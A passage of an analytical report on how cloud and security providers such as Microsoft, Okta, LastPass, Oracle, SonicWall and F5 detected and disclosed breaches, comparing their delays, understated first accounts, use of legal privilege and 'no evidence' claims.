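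The 30-day limit on Microsoft's own logs is one reason to doubt the start date of 15 May. Another is that Microsoft first saw some of the proxy servers the group used to hide its location as early as 9 March. The group may have used these servers for other operations, so the earlier date does not prove that it was reading mail in March.

The date of the key's theft is even less certain. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If the group took the key then, it had the key for about two years before Microsoft noticed.

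### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft warned the owners of personal accounts by text message, by email and through pop-ups in its login app. Some owners told the FBI that they had mistaken the warnings for spam and ignored them.

Congressman Don Bacon, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee, received an email from Microsoft telling him to change his password. He thought it looked strange, so he avoided the link and changed the password directly. A month later the FBI told him that an intruder had been in his account. Bacon had handled a suspicious email as security staff recommend, but a new password would not have kept Storm-0558 out, because its forged tokens worked without one. Microsoft later sent him a second email with details of the intrusion.

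Privacy rules also slowed the warnings. Some victims were government employees whose personal accounts the group had entered. Microsoft could not legally give their names to their employers without consent, and suggested that the government obtain a warrant. Microsoft gave the FBI a list of affected accounts on 10 July. After learning how many people had dismissed the warnings, the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify.

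In the UK, Microsoft at first reported three affected accounts to the National Cyber Security Centre. Between 4 and 14 July, it warned 63 prominent people there whom the group had targeted or compromised. The centre worried that some would not pay attention to the warnings, so it directly briefed those with the most sensitive information.

The Commerce Department had a different complaint. According to the Board, Microsoft publicly named the department as a victim on 11 July without telling it first. *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, which Microsoft published the same day, says the company was sharing details "in coordination with customers". The current versions of that post and the accompanying technical post name no victims, so the Board may have been describing an earlier version or another statement.

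### From an "acquired" key to a crash dump

In the technical post of 11 July, Microsoft (2023) said the group had used an "acquired" key, but did not explain how the group got it. It told customers they did not need to do anything and that, as far as it knew, those it had not contacted were unaffected. Its figure of about 25 organisations was close to the final count of 22. But the companion post mentioned only "a small number" of related personal accounts, and the Board later counted 503.

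Three days later, Microsoft wrote that it had "identified the root cause". Further down in the same post, it wrote that it was still investigating how the group had obtained the key. Microsoft may have meant "root cause" to refer to the flaw in the mail system's check, but a reader of the summary could easily have concluded that it also knew how the key was stolen.

On 6 September Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had "concluded". It said the program that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021, and the system had saved a crash dump, a copy of the failed program's memory used to find the fault. The dump should not have contained the key, but a timing error let the key in. Staff then moved the dump to the corporate network for analysis without noticing the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the dump.

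Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft and called this "the most probable mechanism", but it was cautious only about this last step. It presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding of its investigation, although it had never found a dump containing the key. It also wrote three times in this account that it had corrected the issue it was describing, which would have led customers to believe that it had closed the gap the thieves had used.

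The part about the engineer had more support. The engineer had joined Microsoft through its 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and that Microsoft then gave the engineer a login to its corporate network. The group stole a token and used it to pose as the engineer. It looked for documents about Microsoft's login systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that it found the 2016 key there.

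The correction of 12 March 2024 appeared at the top of the September post, with the original text left unchanged below it.

| Subject | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key in the crash dump | Microsoft's investigation found that the dump contained it | Microsoft has not found any such dump |
| The timing error | Let the key into the dump | Affected only whether the dump could leave the secure system |
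| Moving the dump | Consistent with standard practice | Not forbidden at the time, so it could have happened |
| How the group got the key | Most probably from the dump | "Leading hypothesis": staff errors let the key out, and the group reached it through the engineer's account |

The new hypothesis was close to the old one, but Microsoft no longer had evidence for the specific route. It had told the Board that the crash dump was no more likely than other explanations. It was investigating 46 of them, including insider theft and a quantum computer breaking the encryption. When the Board finished its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

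### Why Microsoft did not correct the post sooner

When Microsoft admitted the error to the Board in November 2023, it said it was considering whether to update the post. The Board asked again in writing. Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering the change "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information", and that it would reassess the post when the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and published one a week later.

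Legal privilege protects communications between a client and its lawyers, but it does not stop a company from publishing a fact it already knows. Microsoft's reply therefore justified keeping its deliberations private, but not leaving the post unchanged. The reply suggests that lawyers were involved in the decision, though their advice is not public. Waiting for the investigation to end also made little sense, because Microsoft had already told customers in the post that it was over.

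Microsoft had called the errors "not material", and its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional hearing in June 2024 that the company had hesitated because it did not consider the new information "useful or actionable", MeriTalk reported. This reasoning has some merit, since the number of victims had not changed and customers had nothing to install or reset.

The Board replied that losing a signing key is serious, but losing it by unknown means is far worse, because the company cannot tell whether it has closed the way in. Customers had also relied on the September post to judge how safe Microsoft's cloud was. This is the stronger argument, because a ministry deciding whether to keep sensitive mail with Microsoft, or whether to pay for extra monitoring, could have acted on a correction. Microsoft could have issued one in a single sentence, without waiting to find the true cause.

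Microsoft did not hide the error from the Board, which thanked it for its full cooperation and believed it had answered every question as well as it could. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat at the June hearing, credited the company for this but criticised its reluctance to be open with the public (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). The Board had repeatedly asked Microsoft about a correction, and without that pressure the September post might have gone uncorrected for longer.

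Microsoft's count of affected organisations was roughly right 22 days after its first warning. But the Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys or sensitive data from Microsoft, so the delay in giving a full account of what the group took has no end date.

### The Midnight Blizzard breach

Before the Board finished its review, Microsoft disclosed a separate breach by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 the group got into an old test account by trying likely passwords on many accounts. That account's permissions let the group read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff.

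Microsoft detected this breach itself on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) said there was "no evidence" that the group had reached customer environments, source code or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails also contained passwords or other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the company was contacting those customers as it found the secrets.

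The January statement may have been accurate at the time, because Microsoft said it had seen evidence of the further access only "in recent weeks". But Microsoft knew in January that the group had copied emails and attachments, and security staff's mail was likely to include messages from customers. It said then that it was notifying affected employees and would notify customers if they needed to act.

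In April, US federal agencies were ordered to analyse their emails with Microsoft and reset compromised passwords, according to Fortune (2024). More than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities were also exposed. Some customers learned only in late June, more than five months after the first announcement, that the group had accessed their correspondence. Microsoft's notice included a link to arrange a review of the stolen messages, and some recipients asked on Reddit whether it was a phishing attempt, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Microsoft had faced the same problem with its warnings the year before.

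### What Microsoft has changed

The Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report and apologised to those affected. He said Microsoft was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it and would tie part of senior executives' pay to security. It was also adding its own hidden data to tokens, which should help it spot forgeries.

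By September 2024 Microsoft had moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware and started replacing them automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) reported that a single software library now checked 90% of the business login system's tokens for Microsoft's own applications. Engineering teams were starting to keep security logs for at least two years, and the company had new procedures for telling customers about incidents. These changes address the old key, the faulty check and the missing logs. But the report still referred to the methods "we suspect" the group had used, so Microsoft apparently had not established how the group stole the key.

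In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported more than 350 new detection rules, with a growing emphasis on unusual behaviour over known signs of attack. The company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft had listed 28 objectives the year before.

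Microsoft reported all these figures itself. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve basic security, but that was in April 2024, before most of the changes. No independent assessment of the programme from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so customers have only Microsoft's word that it would now notice a forged token before they did.

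## How do the delays compare, and what caused them?

The five companies first warned customers between 14 and 110 days after the first known intrusion, and the delays occurred at different stages. DigiNotar, and Okta in 2022, saw signs of an intruder early but told customers weeks later. LastPass and Microsoft were slow to notice the intrusions. RSA warned its customers almost at once but never told the public what the thieves had taken.

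### The six breaches side by side

Each delay in the table starts on the last date to its left and ends on the date shown. A question mark means the evidence supports more than one date.

| Breach | First known intrusion | First to detect it | Noticing delay | Notice delay | Full-account delay | First stated scope | Final scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3 March 2011? | An RSA employee | To 16 March?: 13 days | To 17 March: 1 day | Never | "Certain information" about SecurID | Probably seeds; RSA never confirmed it |
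| DigiNotar | 17 June 2011 | Its own certificate check | To 19 July: 32 days | To 30 August: 42 days | To 5 September: 6 days | At least one false certificate still valid | At least 531 issued, 199 of them missed in July |
| Okta 2022 | 16 January 2022 | Okta's own alert | To 20 January?: 4 days | To 22 March: 61 days | To 19 April: 28 days | A failed attempt on one account | Two customers |
| LastPass | 12 August 2022 | Amazon's monitoring tool | To 2 November?: 82 days | To 30 November: 28 days | To 1 March 2023: 91 days | "Certain elements" of customers' information | Vaults, login-code seeds, part of the key to some business vaults |
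| Microsoft | 15 May 2023? | The US State Department | To 26 June: 42 days | None (first warning 19 June) | Never; cause unknown | About 25 organisations and "a small number" of personal accounts | 22 organisations, 503 personal accounts, possibly other keys |
| Okta 2023 | 28 September 2023 | 1Password, a customer | To 17 October: 19 days | To 19 October: 2 days | To 29 November: 41 days | A "very small number" of customers | Files of 134 customers, contact details of nearly all |

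Customers waited 14 days from the first intrusion to the first warning at RSA, 21 at Okta in 2023, 35 at Microsoft, 65 at Okta in 2022, 74 at DigiNotar and 110 at LastPass. The choice of recognition date, which matters most for Okta in 2022, does not affect these figures. Where providers gave a complete account, it came between 62 days (Okta in 2023) and 201 days (LastPass) after the first intrusion.

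The last table entry for RSA relies on accounts from outside the company. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote in 2024 that the attackers had stolen the secret keys used to generate login codes, but its footnote mentions only "sensitive information".

The providers' own staff or tools gave the first signal in four of the six breaches. This count overstates how well they did, because DigiNotar told customers only after a Gmail user had made the evidence public, and Okta only after an extortion gang had. Only RSA and LastPass announced a breach without outside pressure.

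All six first accounts either understated the loss or were too vague to show its size. Honest investigators can produce this pattern too, because they tend to err on the low side. If they count only the losses they have found so far, the count can only rise as they keep looking. The pattern would be more suspicious if honest errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, since six low ones would then happen by chance only one time in 64.

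Okta's 2022 count fell from 366 customers to two because Okta had started from a maximum rather than a count of known losses. Upward revisions are therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but a provider that publishes a count of known losses should call it a minimum.

### Why the companies noticed late

The six noticing delays add up to 192 days. For 144 of those days, no one has shown that the provider had received a signal it could have acted on. The other 48 days, a quarter of the total, came after an alert or a customer's report.

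Better detection might have shortened the 144 days. DigiNotar's automatic check was not working, and Microsoft had no alarm for tokens it had not issued. The LastPass intruder was harder to detect, having used an engineer's valid credentials and behaved much like the engineer for two months.

Missing logs mainly hampered later efforts to work out what had happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft lacked the records to establish how or when the group stole its key. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. For the stolen key, which Microsoft created in 2016 and blocked in June 2023, that would mean keeping logs until at least mid-2025, whereas Microsoft's standard practice was to keep them for 30 days.

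The 48 days of delay after a first signal would have been easier to avoid. LastPass lost 18 of them because Amazon's alert went to a mailing list where nobody knew who was responsible for investigating it. Okta lost another 18 in 2023, and Microsoft lost ten, while looking for the cause on their customers' side.

A provider that blames the customer's device will usually be right, so it learns not to investigate further. It could catch the exceptions by searching its own systems at the same time. According to Bradbury's timeline, Okta found the misused account three days after BeyondTrust gave it an IP address the intruder had used. If Okta had asked for that address when BeyondTrust first reported the attack on 2 October, and had worked at the same speed, it would have found the account 11 days sooner.

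### Why the companies disclosed so little

Every provider faced uncertainty in the first days. Microsoft was so reluctant to share unconfirmed findings that it put off contacting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, although the two had worked together for years. CISA, which had been investigating the same intrusion separately, eventually contacted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that by then CISA had reproduced most of the attack in a test account, and Microsoft had noticed the test. CISA also reviewed Microsoft's public statements and found that they did not explain, among other things, what else the stolen key could open or whether the group could have reached other keys.

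RSA's stated reason, that details would help other attackers, did not cover the plain fact that seeds were missing.

Fear of a falling share price may have contributed to delays, but this is hard to prove. Okta's shares fell 10.4% in March 2022, when it had kept quiet for two months. They fell 11% in October 2023, when it told customers within two days of finding the intruder, according to *Okta Confirms Breach of Support Case Management System* (Gately, 2023), which cites CNBC. Investors did not obviously reward Okta for disclosing faster. Two price falls cannot show what investors would have done if Okta had acted differently, especially as the later one followed a second breach in two years. Still, a manager who looked only at these figures would expect a certain loss from disclosing now and a similar loss from disclosing later, or perhaps none if the breach never came out.

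Fear of lawsuits has left more evidence, because researchers have asked the lawyers about it.

### How lawyers shape an investigation

If a lawyer hires the forensic firm that investigates a breach, US legal privilege may cover the firm's work and keep it out of court. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the security company CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them as standard practice not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in 20, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

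Many lawyers traced this caution to two US court cases in 2020, one involving the bank Capital One. The court cases made them less confident that they could keep such reports from people suing their clients. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and fewer than a quarter did afterwards.

When a report exists, lawyers often help write it. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether he could write that a certain server was vulnerable. A lawyer said he would order a full report only if the breach had affected nobody, because there would then be no risk of anyone seeing it. This biases the written record toward breaches that make companies look good.

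The same precautions can slow an investigation. Some lawyers insist on joining every call and email between the forensic firm and its client, and many prefer to hire a firm that has never seen the client's network. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence may disappear while requests pass through the lawyer. Most of the lawyers also said they limited what they told third parties because they feared losing the privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues list insurers, regulators and supply-chain partners among those affected, and a trust provider's customers are in a similar position.

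The researchers did not record the interviews or speak to companies' in-house lawyers, and they acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove its cause. But they covered one part of the market well, reaching lawyers at 70% of the firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

Of the companies involved in the six breaches, only Microsoft is on record as citing privilege, which it did when the Board asked about its uncorrected post. The RSA and DigiNotar breaches happened nine years before the Capital One ruling. Okta gave customers and partners its forensic firm's report on the 2023 breach, so a provider can share such a report if it chooses. However, the fullest accounts of the DigiNotar, LastPass and Microsoft breaches all came from investigations that a public authority commissioned or ran. Nobody published a comparable investigation of the RSA breach,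 and the public still does not know for certain what the thieves could read.

The pressure to write less has probably grown since the interviews. The law firm Greenberg Traurig observed in a 2025 note, *Privilege Under Pressure*, that recent US rulings had made it harder to protect breach documents. It advised companies to consider controlling who receives updates on an investigation, and in what form.

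### Did the companies play their breaches down on purpose?

To show that a company deliberately minimised a breach, a critic needs evidence that the company knew a fact that made the breach look worse and chose to omit it or to leave an error uncorrected. Neither a bad outcome nor a motive is enough.

| Breach | What the company knew and left out | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Probably that the stolen file held secret SecurID material | Yes, though RSA said it withheld details to protect customers |
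| DigiNotar | The entire breach, for six weeks | The silence was; its later assurances may have been ignorance |
| Okta 2022 | Details in Sitel's full report, which arrived before Okta called the attempt "unsuccessful" | Unclear; haste would explain it equally well |
| LastPass | That the thief had an encrypted key to the customer backups | Perhaps; LastPass seems to have thought the key useless by itself |
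| Microsoft | Soon after publication, that it had no evidence of the key in a crash dump | The original error was not; leaving it in place was |
| Okta 2023 | Nothing that anyone has shown | No |

The charge of deliberate omission is therefore well supported against RSA, DigiNotar and Microsoft, as long as "deliberate" means that they knowingly left information out, not that they planned to deceive. RSA's managers may have believed that silence protected customers. Microsoft told government investigators about its error, which a company trying to hide it would probably not have done.

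People who know a company sometimes vouch for its character. In ASIS International's *Okta Admits Breach Impacted 366 Clients*, a commentator named Gordon praised Okta's culture and said he would be "shocked" if the company had acted with malicious intent. He may be right, but customers had no way to verify his judgment.

Amit Yoran, who ran the security company Tenable and was an Okta customer, wrote in an open letter that two months was too long. He said Okta should have disclosed the compromise in January, or after "a competent and timely forensic analysis", as quoted in TechTarget's *Okta provides new details on Lapsus$ attack*. This standard is more practical than one that depends on intent, because customers can judge it from dates alone.

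### What "no evidence" is worth

Breached companies often report finding no evidence of some further harm. How much this should reassure customers depends on whether the harm would have left evidence.

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that the intruder took customers' data. Let *d* be the probability that such a theft would leave a trace the investigators would find. If they search and find nothing, the probability of a theft becomes:

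p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 50%. If a theft would leave a findable trace 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of theft to about 9%. If it would leave one only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 47%. If it could not leave one at all, the probability stays at 50%. The company can truthfully announce "no evidence" in all three cases.

For business email in Microsoft's 2023 breach, *d* was close to 100% if the customer had paid for the detailed log, because the intruders could not avoid leaving entries in it. Without the log, *d* was close to zero. A customer who had the log and found no strange entries had good reason to think its email had not been accessed.

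The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that when Microsoft searched for the source of the stolen key, it found no sign of a break-in at the system that held its signing keys. But the key had got out somehow, so the search gave customers little assurance that no other key had got out the same way.

Nobody could estimate *d* at DigiNotar because, as Hoogstraaten and colleagues found, the intruder controlled the machines that stored the logs. A provider in that position should treat every certificate or key on those machines as compromised.

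Sometimes the evidence exists but investigators look in the wrong place. In October 2023 Bradbury told Okta customers that there was "no impact" on those who had received no message, although Okta's own records listed a download that included most of their names. When LastPass reported "no evidence" on 15 September 2022, it meant that it had found none in the places it had searched. Amazon's logs were already recording the theft of the backups, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

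Providers can also fail to address what customers want to know. Early on 22 March 2022, Bradbury wrote that Okta had "no evidence of ongoing malicious activity" beyond what it had detected in January. Customers already knew from the screenshots that somebody had had access in January, and they wanted to know what that person had done.

Providers could fix most of this by adding one sentence that says which records they searched, which dates those records covered, and whether the theft would have appeared in them.

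### The case for waiting

The best argument for delay is that a warning may also reach the intruder, who can then destroy evidence, copy everything within reach or prepare another way back in. In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had to weigh shutting down the compromised systems against leaving them running so that it could study the intrusion and make sure the intruders could not return. The intruders lost access when Microsoft blocked the stolen key, and almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes.

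Early explanations are also often wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who knew that somebody had hacked the IT director's computer and was sure that the attackers had got in through it. Timestamps later showed that the breach had started before that computer was hacked. If the company had announced this theory, its customers might have wasted days guarding against the wrong attack, as Britain's investigators did when they collected phones on Microsoft's early advice. Warnings also create work for customers, as Okta's maximum figure did in 2022.

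These are good reasons to delay for days, but they do not explain the long waits in the table. The danger of alerting an intruder mostly ends when the intruder is out. Microsoft blocked the forged tokens 11 days after the State Department's call, and Okta shut the misused account one day after finding it in 2023. DigiNotar believed by the end of July that it had contained its breach, and in January 2022 Okta suspended the Sitel engineer's account within 70 minutes, but both then said nothing for weeks. LastPass had a better reason to wait, because its security team learned of the alerts a week after the intruder's last known activity and could not be sure the intruder had gone, but it still took another 28 days to warn anyone.

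Because an explanation may be wrong, providers have a reason to leave it out of the first warning. Customers can replace a password without knowing how a thief got it.

### What a provider can say while it is still unsure

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers tell customers both what they know and what they do not know during an investigation, and promptly correct significant errors. This is easier to picture with an example. On 15 September 2022 LastPass could have sent its customers something like this:

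> An intruder copied some of our source code in August. The copied files include an encrypted key to our customer backups. We believe the intruder does not have the second key needed to unlock it, but we are still checking. We do not know everything the intruder did, because some evidence on the affected laptop is gone. If you store passwords for email, banking, cryptocurrency or company administration with us, you may want to change them now. We will write again by 30 September, even if we have nothing new.

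LastPass had the information for such a message by then. The message would have alarmed customers, and some would have left. Lawyers suing the company would have quoted it. But it contains no guess about the cause and no admission of fault, and it would meet the standard of "no adjectives, no adverbs" that one lawyer in the privilege study set for forensic reports.

It would also have given the thief little new information, because the thief already had the files. Customers who acted on it would have started changing their passwords 98 days before LastPass disclosed the theft of the vaults.

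## Were these five companies exceptional?

The five companies were not unusually slow to notice intruders. They were probably worse than average at telling customers, but nobody can say by how much, because badly handled breaches are more likely to become famous. Three other large providers, Oracle, SonicWall and F5, also had problems with disclosure in 2025, so the problem goes well beyond these five.

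### The breaches nobody can count

A provider that finds an intruder, warns its customers the same week and never has to correct itself gives journalists and regulators little to write about. Suppose 20 of 100 provider breaches involve a late or misleading warning. If half of those become well known, but only one in 40 of the others does, ten of the 12 well-known breaches will involve a late or misleading warning. Someone who knew only those 12 would put the rate of such warnings at 83% instead of 20%.

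Other gaps in the record make providers look better than they are.

| Gap in the record | Conclusion it distorts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Well-handled breaches attract little attention | How often providers warn late or understate | Looks too high |
| Some providers never notice the intruder | How long providers take to notice | Looks too short |
| Some providers notice and tell nobody | How often providers keep silent | Looks too low |
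| Logs of the first intrusion expire | How long providers took in the known cases | Looks too short |
| No outsider checks the provider's account | How often first accounts are wrong | Looks too low |

These errors do not cancel out, because most of them affect different conclusions. The measured delays in noticing breaches are minimums, but the estimate of how often companies understate breaches could be wrong in either direction. Famous cases inflate it, but understatements that nobody uncovers are counted as accurate disclosures, which lowers it.

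The five cases are safer evidence about causes, but they cannot show how common those causes are. LastPass sent an alert to the wrong mailing list, and Okta searched the wrong log entries. Any provider can check itself for those faults, whether or not other companies have them.

### How long other victims take to notice

The best baseline comes from the incident-response firm Mandiant, whose figures for 2025 draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Mandiant found that breaches took a median of 14 days to detect. The median for the six breaches at the five companies was about 25 days, or 37 if Okta recognised its 2022 breach only when the screenshots appeared, so the five were slow by that standard. But Mandiant's median for espionage cases was 122 days, and none of the six took that long. The espionage median is the fairer comparison for RSA and Microsoft, whose intruders seem to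 have been spies. The overall median is the fairer one for the Okta breach in which an extortion gang got in through a contractor.

In 52% of Mandiant's cases the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the other 14%. The five companies' rate of four in six is slightly better, but this means little because, with a 52% chance of self-discovery in each case, at least four in six would occur by luck nearly 40% of the time.

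Intruders had also been in the victim's systems for longer when an outsider reported the breach. The median was 25 days, compared with nine when victims found the evidence themselves, according to a summary on longform.social.

Mandiant's sample differs from trust providers, mostly in ways that make its figures too optimistic for them. In 44% of ransomware cases, victims first learned of the breach from the attackers, who announce themselves because they want to be paid. A thief who has copied a signing key benefits from staying hidden. Mandiant also sees only victims who know they have a problem, and dwell time ends when the victim finds the intruder, so it doesn't include how long the victim's customers then waited to be told.

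The longest intrusions are the hardest to measure. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a program that gives intruders hidden access to network equipment, lasted 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warned in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* that this gap leaves victims unable to see how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion went. He also described attackers who steal keys from software suppliers and use them to enter the suppliers' customers, so Mandiant is familiar with breaches that spread from provider to customer.

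### Oracle denies a cloud breach

On 20 March 2025 a hacker offered to sell millions of records, supposedly from Oracle's cloud servers and covering more than 140,000 customer accounts. Oracle, which sells business software and rents out computing power, told customers, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It added that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data.

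About two weeks later, Oracle's staff privately told some clients that an attacker had got into a "legacy environment" that had been out of use for eight years. Oracle sent written notices on 7 April, 18 days after the hacker's post. In one, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack*, Oracle said that a hacker had published user names from "two obsolete servers" that had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its main cloud service.

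The security researcher Kevin Beaumont thought the servers probably ran Oracle Classic, the company's older cloud service. If so, Oracle's denial depended on a product name. Oracle told customers which of its brands the thief had not entered, but didn't answer their question about whether somebody had stolen their logins from the company.

Oracle's claim that the data was old is doubtful too. A person familiar with the breach said that some of the logins dated from 2024. *Oracle intrusion*, by the German technology site heise, reported that the site's samples from the attacker contained email addresses, scrambled passwords and timestamps as late as March 2025. Recent timestamps do not prove that the logins still worked, and the hacker admitted being unable to crack the passwords. The harm may therefore have been as small as Oracle said. But a customer who believed the first statement had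 no reason to change any passwords, and someone else might still crack them.

It is unclear how much Oracle knew when it issued the denial. SecurityWeek relayed a publicly unconfirmed allegation that Oracle had learned of a possible breach in late February and removed the intruder in early March, after a ransom demand. If it is true, Oracle knew about the break-in when it denied one, and the denial was deliberately misleading.

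### SonicWall's figure of 5%

SonicWall makes firewalls, devices that control the traffic into and out of a company's network. It also offers online backups of the firewalls' settings, which include encrypted passwords and keys. In early September 2025, it noticed suspicious downloads of these backups, according to its *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience*.

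SonicWall kept a dated list of changes to its public notice. It published the notice on 17 September and added that evening that the theft affected fewer than 5% of firewalls. After an investigation with Mandiant, it said on 8 October, 21 days after the first notice, that the intruder had accessed the backups of every customer who had used the service. By then, public agencies had passed on the earlier, lower estimate. On 22 September, CSA Singapore's *Compromised SonicWall Backup Firewall Preference Files* (2025) repeated the 5% figure, and CISA's *SonicWall Releases Advisory for Customers after Security Incident* (2025) referred to "a subset of customers".

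The correction was smaller than a jump from 5% to 100%, because the 5% was a share of all SonicWall firewalls and the 100% was a share of customers who used the backup service. If only 8% of firewalls had backups, for example, the original figure should have been 8%. SonicWall's notice does not give the number of backup users, so the size of the error is unknown. There was an error, though, because SonicWall had to issue new lists of affected devices, and customers who had found nothing on the September list had to check again. In its closing statement, SonicWall praised its "frequent and transparent communication" and did not mention the 5%.

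SonicWall has not said when the intruder first got in, according to *Marquis sues firewall provider SonicWall*. Marquis, which makes software for banks, suffered a ransomware attack in August 2025. It alleges in its lawsuit that the attackers got in with settings and emergency passcodes stolen from SonicWall, SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion* reported. SonicWall denies a direct connection, according to TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall*. If Marquis is right, the thieves were using the backups before SonicWall noticed the downloads.

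### F5 and the approved delay

F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment and software that directs and screens network traffic for many large organisations, including most of the Fortune 500. On 9 August 2025 it learned that intruders working for a state had entered its systems. It told the public 67 days later, on 15 October. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), its report to the US securities regulator, states that the Justice Department had decided on 12 September that delaying disclosure was warranted.

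The department's decision explains the last 33 days of the delay. F5 had known about the intruders for 34 days before that decision, and it has not explained that earlier delay. When customers asked its security chief, Christopher Burger, why F5 had not spoken sooner, he answered in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had "strived" to be timely and accurate and had worked closely with law enforcement.

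The delay did have some benefit for customers. The thieves had copied information about BIG-IP flaws that F5 had not yet fixed, and by the time F5 announced the breach, it had updates ready for the serious ones. Customers downloaded the new versions 24,000 times in about a week. If F5 had announced the breach in August, customers would have had fewer ways to protect themselves, but the warning would have made many of them check that their devices' control pages were off the public internet, as F5 advises. The thieves had the details of the flaws throughout the delay. Waiting a few weeks to finish the updates is easy to defend, but F5 has not shown that it needed more than two months.

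F5 took much longer to notice its intruders than any of the five companies did. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) reports that, according to people F5 had briefed, the intruders broke in in late 2023, about 20 months before F5 found them. The intruders then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed called this a typical way to outlast a company's logs, which are expensive to keep. F5 gave no start date and described only "long-term, persistent access".

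If the logs had expired, F5's statement that it had "no evidence" of access to its customer database offers little reassurance about the early months. Its statement that nobody had altered its source code is stronger, because two outside security firms reviewed that finding and investigators can compare versions of a program long after the logs are gone.

In other respects F5's first public account was frank. It admitted losing source code, information about unfixed flaws and some customers' configuration details, and that description still appears accurate. F5's shares fell by more than 10% the next day, so investors treated it no better than they had treated Okta.

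F5 later had to correct its account of a flaw in its BIG-IP product. In March 2026 it announced that the flaw, which it had treated as a way to disrupt the system, also let attackers run their own programs on it, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported. NCSC NZ's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) warned that attackers were reportedly exploiting it. No public evidence connects the flaw with the stolen files. F5 had urged customers to replace the affected versions in October 2025, so those who did were probably safe, but those who delayed because the flaw seemed minor were still exposed.

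### Providers that did better

1Password, the password manager company that first noticed Okta's breach in 2023, was itself breached in November 2026. It began investigating on 19 November and told the public six days later. An intruder had taken over an employee's account at GitHub, where 1Password keeps source code, and used it to put malicious code on the company's servers. The malicious code copied customers' names, email addresses and other account data.

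1Password (2026) listed each type of stolen data and explained what a thief could do with it. The most sensitive items were tokens from emailed links for joining or recovering an account, and the company separately warned the small number of customers who were using such links. To use a token, a thief would also have needed to pass a company login or enter a six-digit code sent by email. 1Password therefore replaced those codes with ones of ten letters and digits, raising the number of possible codes from a million to more than three quadrillion.

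Hanson (2026) reported in *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* that 1Password had not disclosed how many people were affected or how the intruder got into the employee's account. Both were still unknown on 30 November, according to *The breach of 1Password's backend systems and the account data taken* (2026). 1Password also has not published the date of the first intrusion, so we don't know how long the company took to notice it.

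1Password's statement resembles LastPass's early ones in 2022, in which the company also said that source code had been stolen, vaults were safe and customers did not need to do anything. There is more reason to trust 1Password's, because the company admitted the loss of customer data at once and its vaults need a Secret Key as well as a password. The company does not hold that key, so a thief with a copied vault could not open it just by guessing the password. But 1Password's statement was only ten days old on 5 December 2026, and LastPass customers did not learn that somebody had reached their data until 97 days after that company's first statement.

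There has been more time for errors to surface in the warnings Comodo issued in 2011 and CircleCI issued in 2023, both within days. CircleCI did not change its main instruction, which was to replace every stored secret.

Comodo and CircleCI both had records that showed what the intruder had done. DigiNotar had no such records. CircleCI also took a customer's report as a possible sign of trouble in its own systems, which Okta was slow to do. None of this required technology that the five companies lacked. Comodo's system for recording certificates was an ordinary part of its business, and Okta already had the log entries it was looking for.

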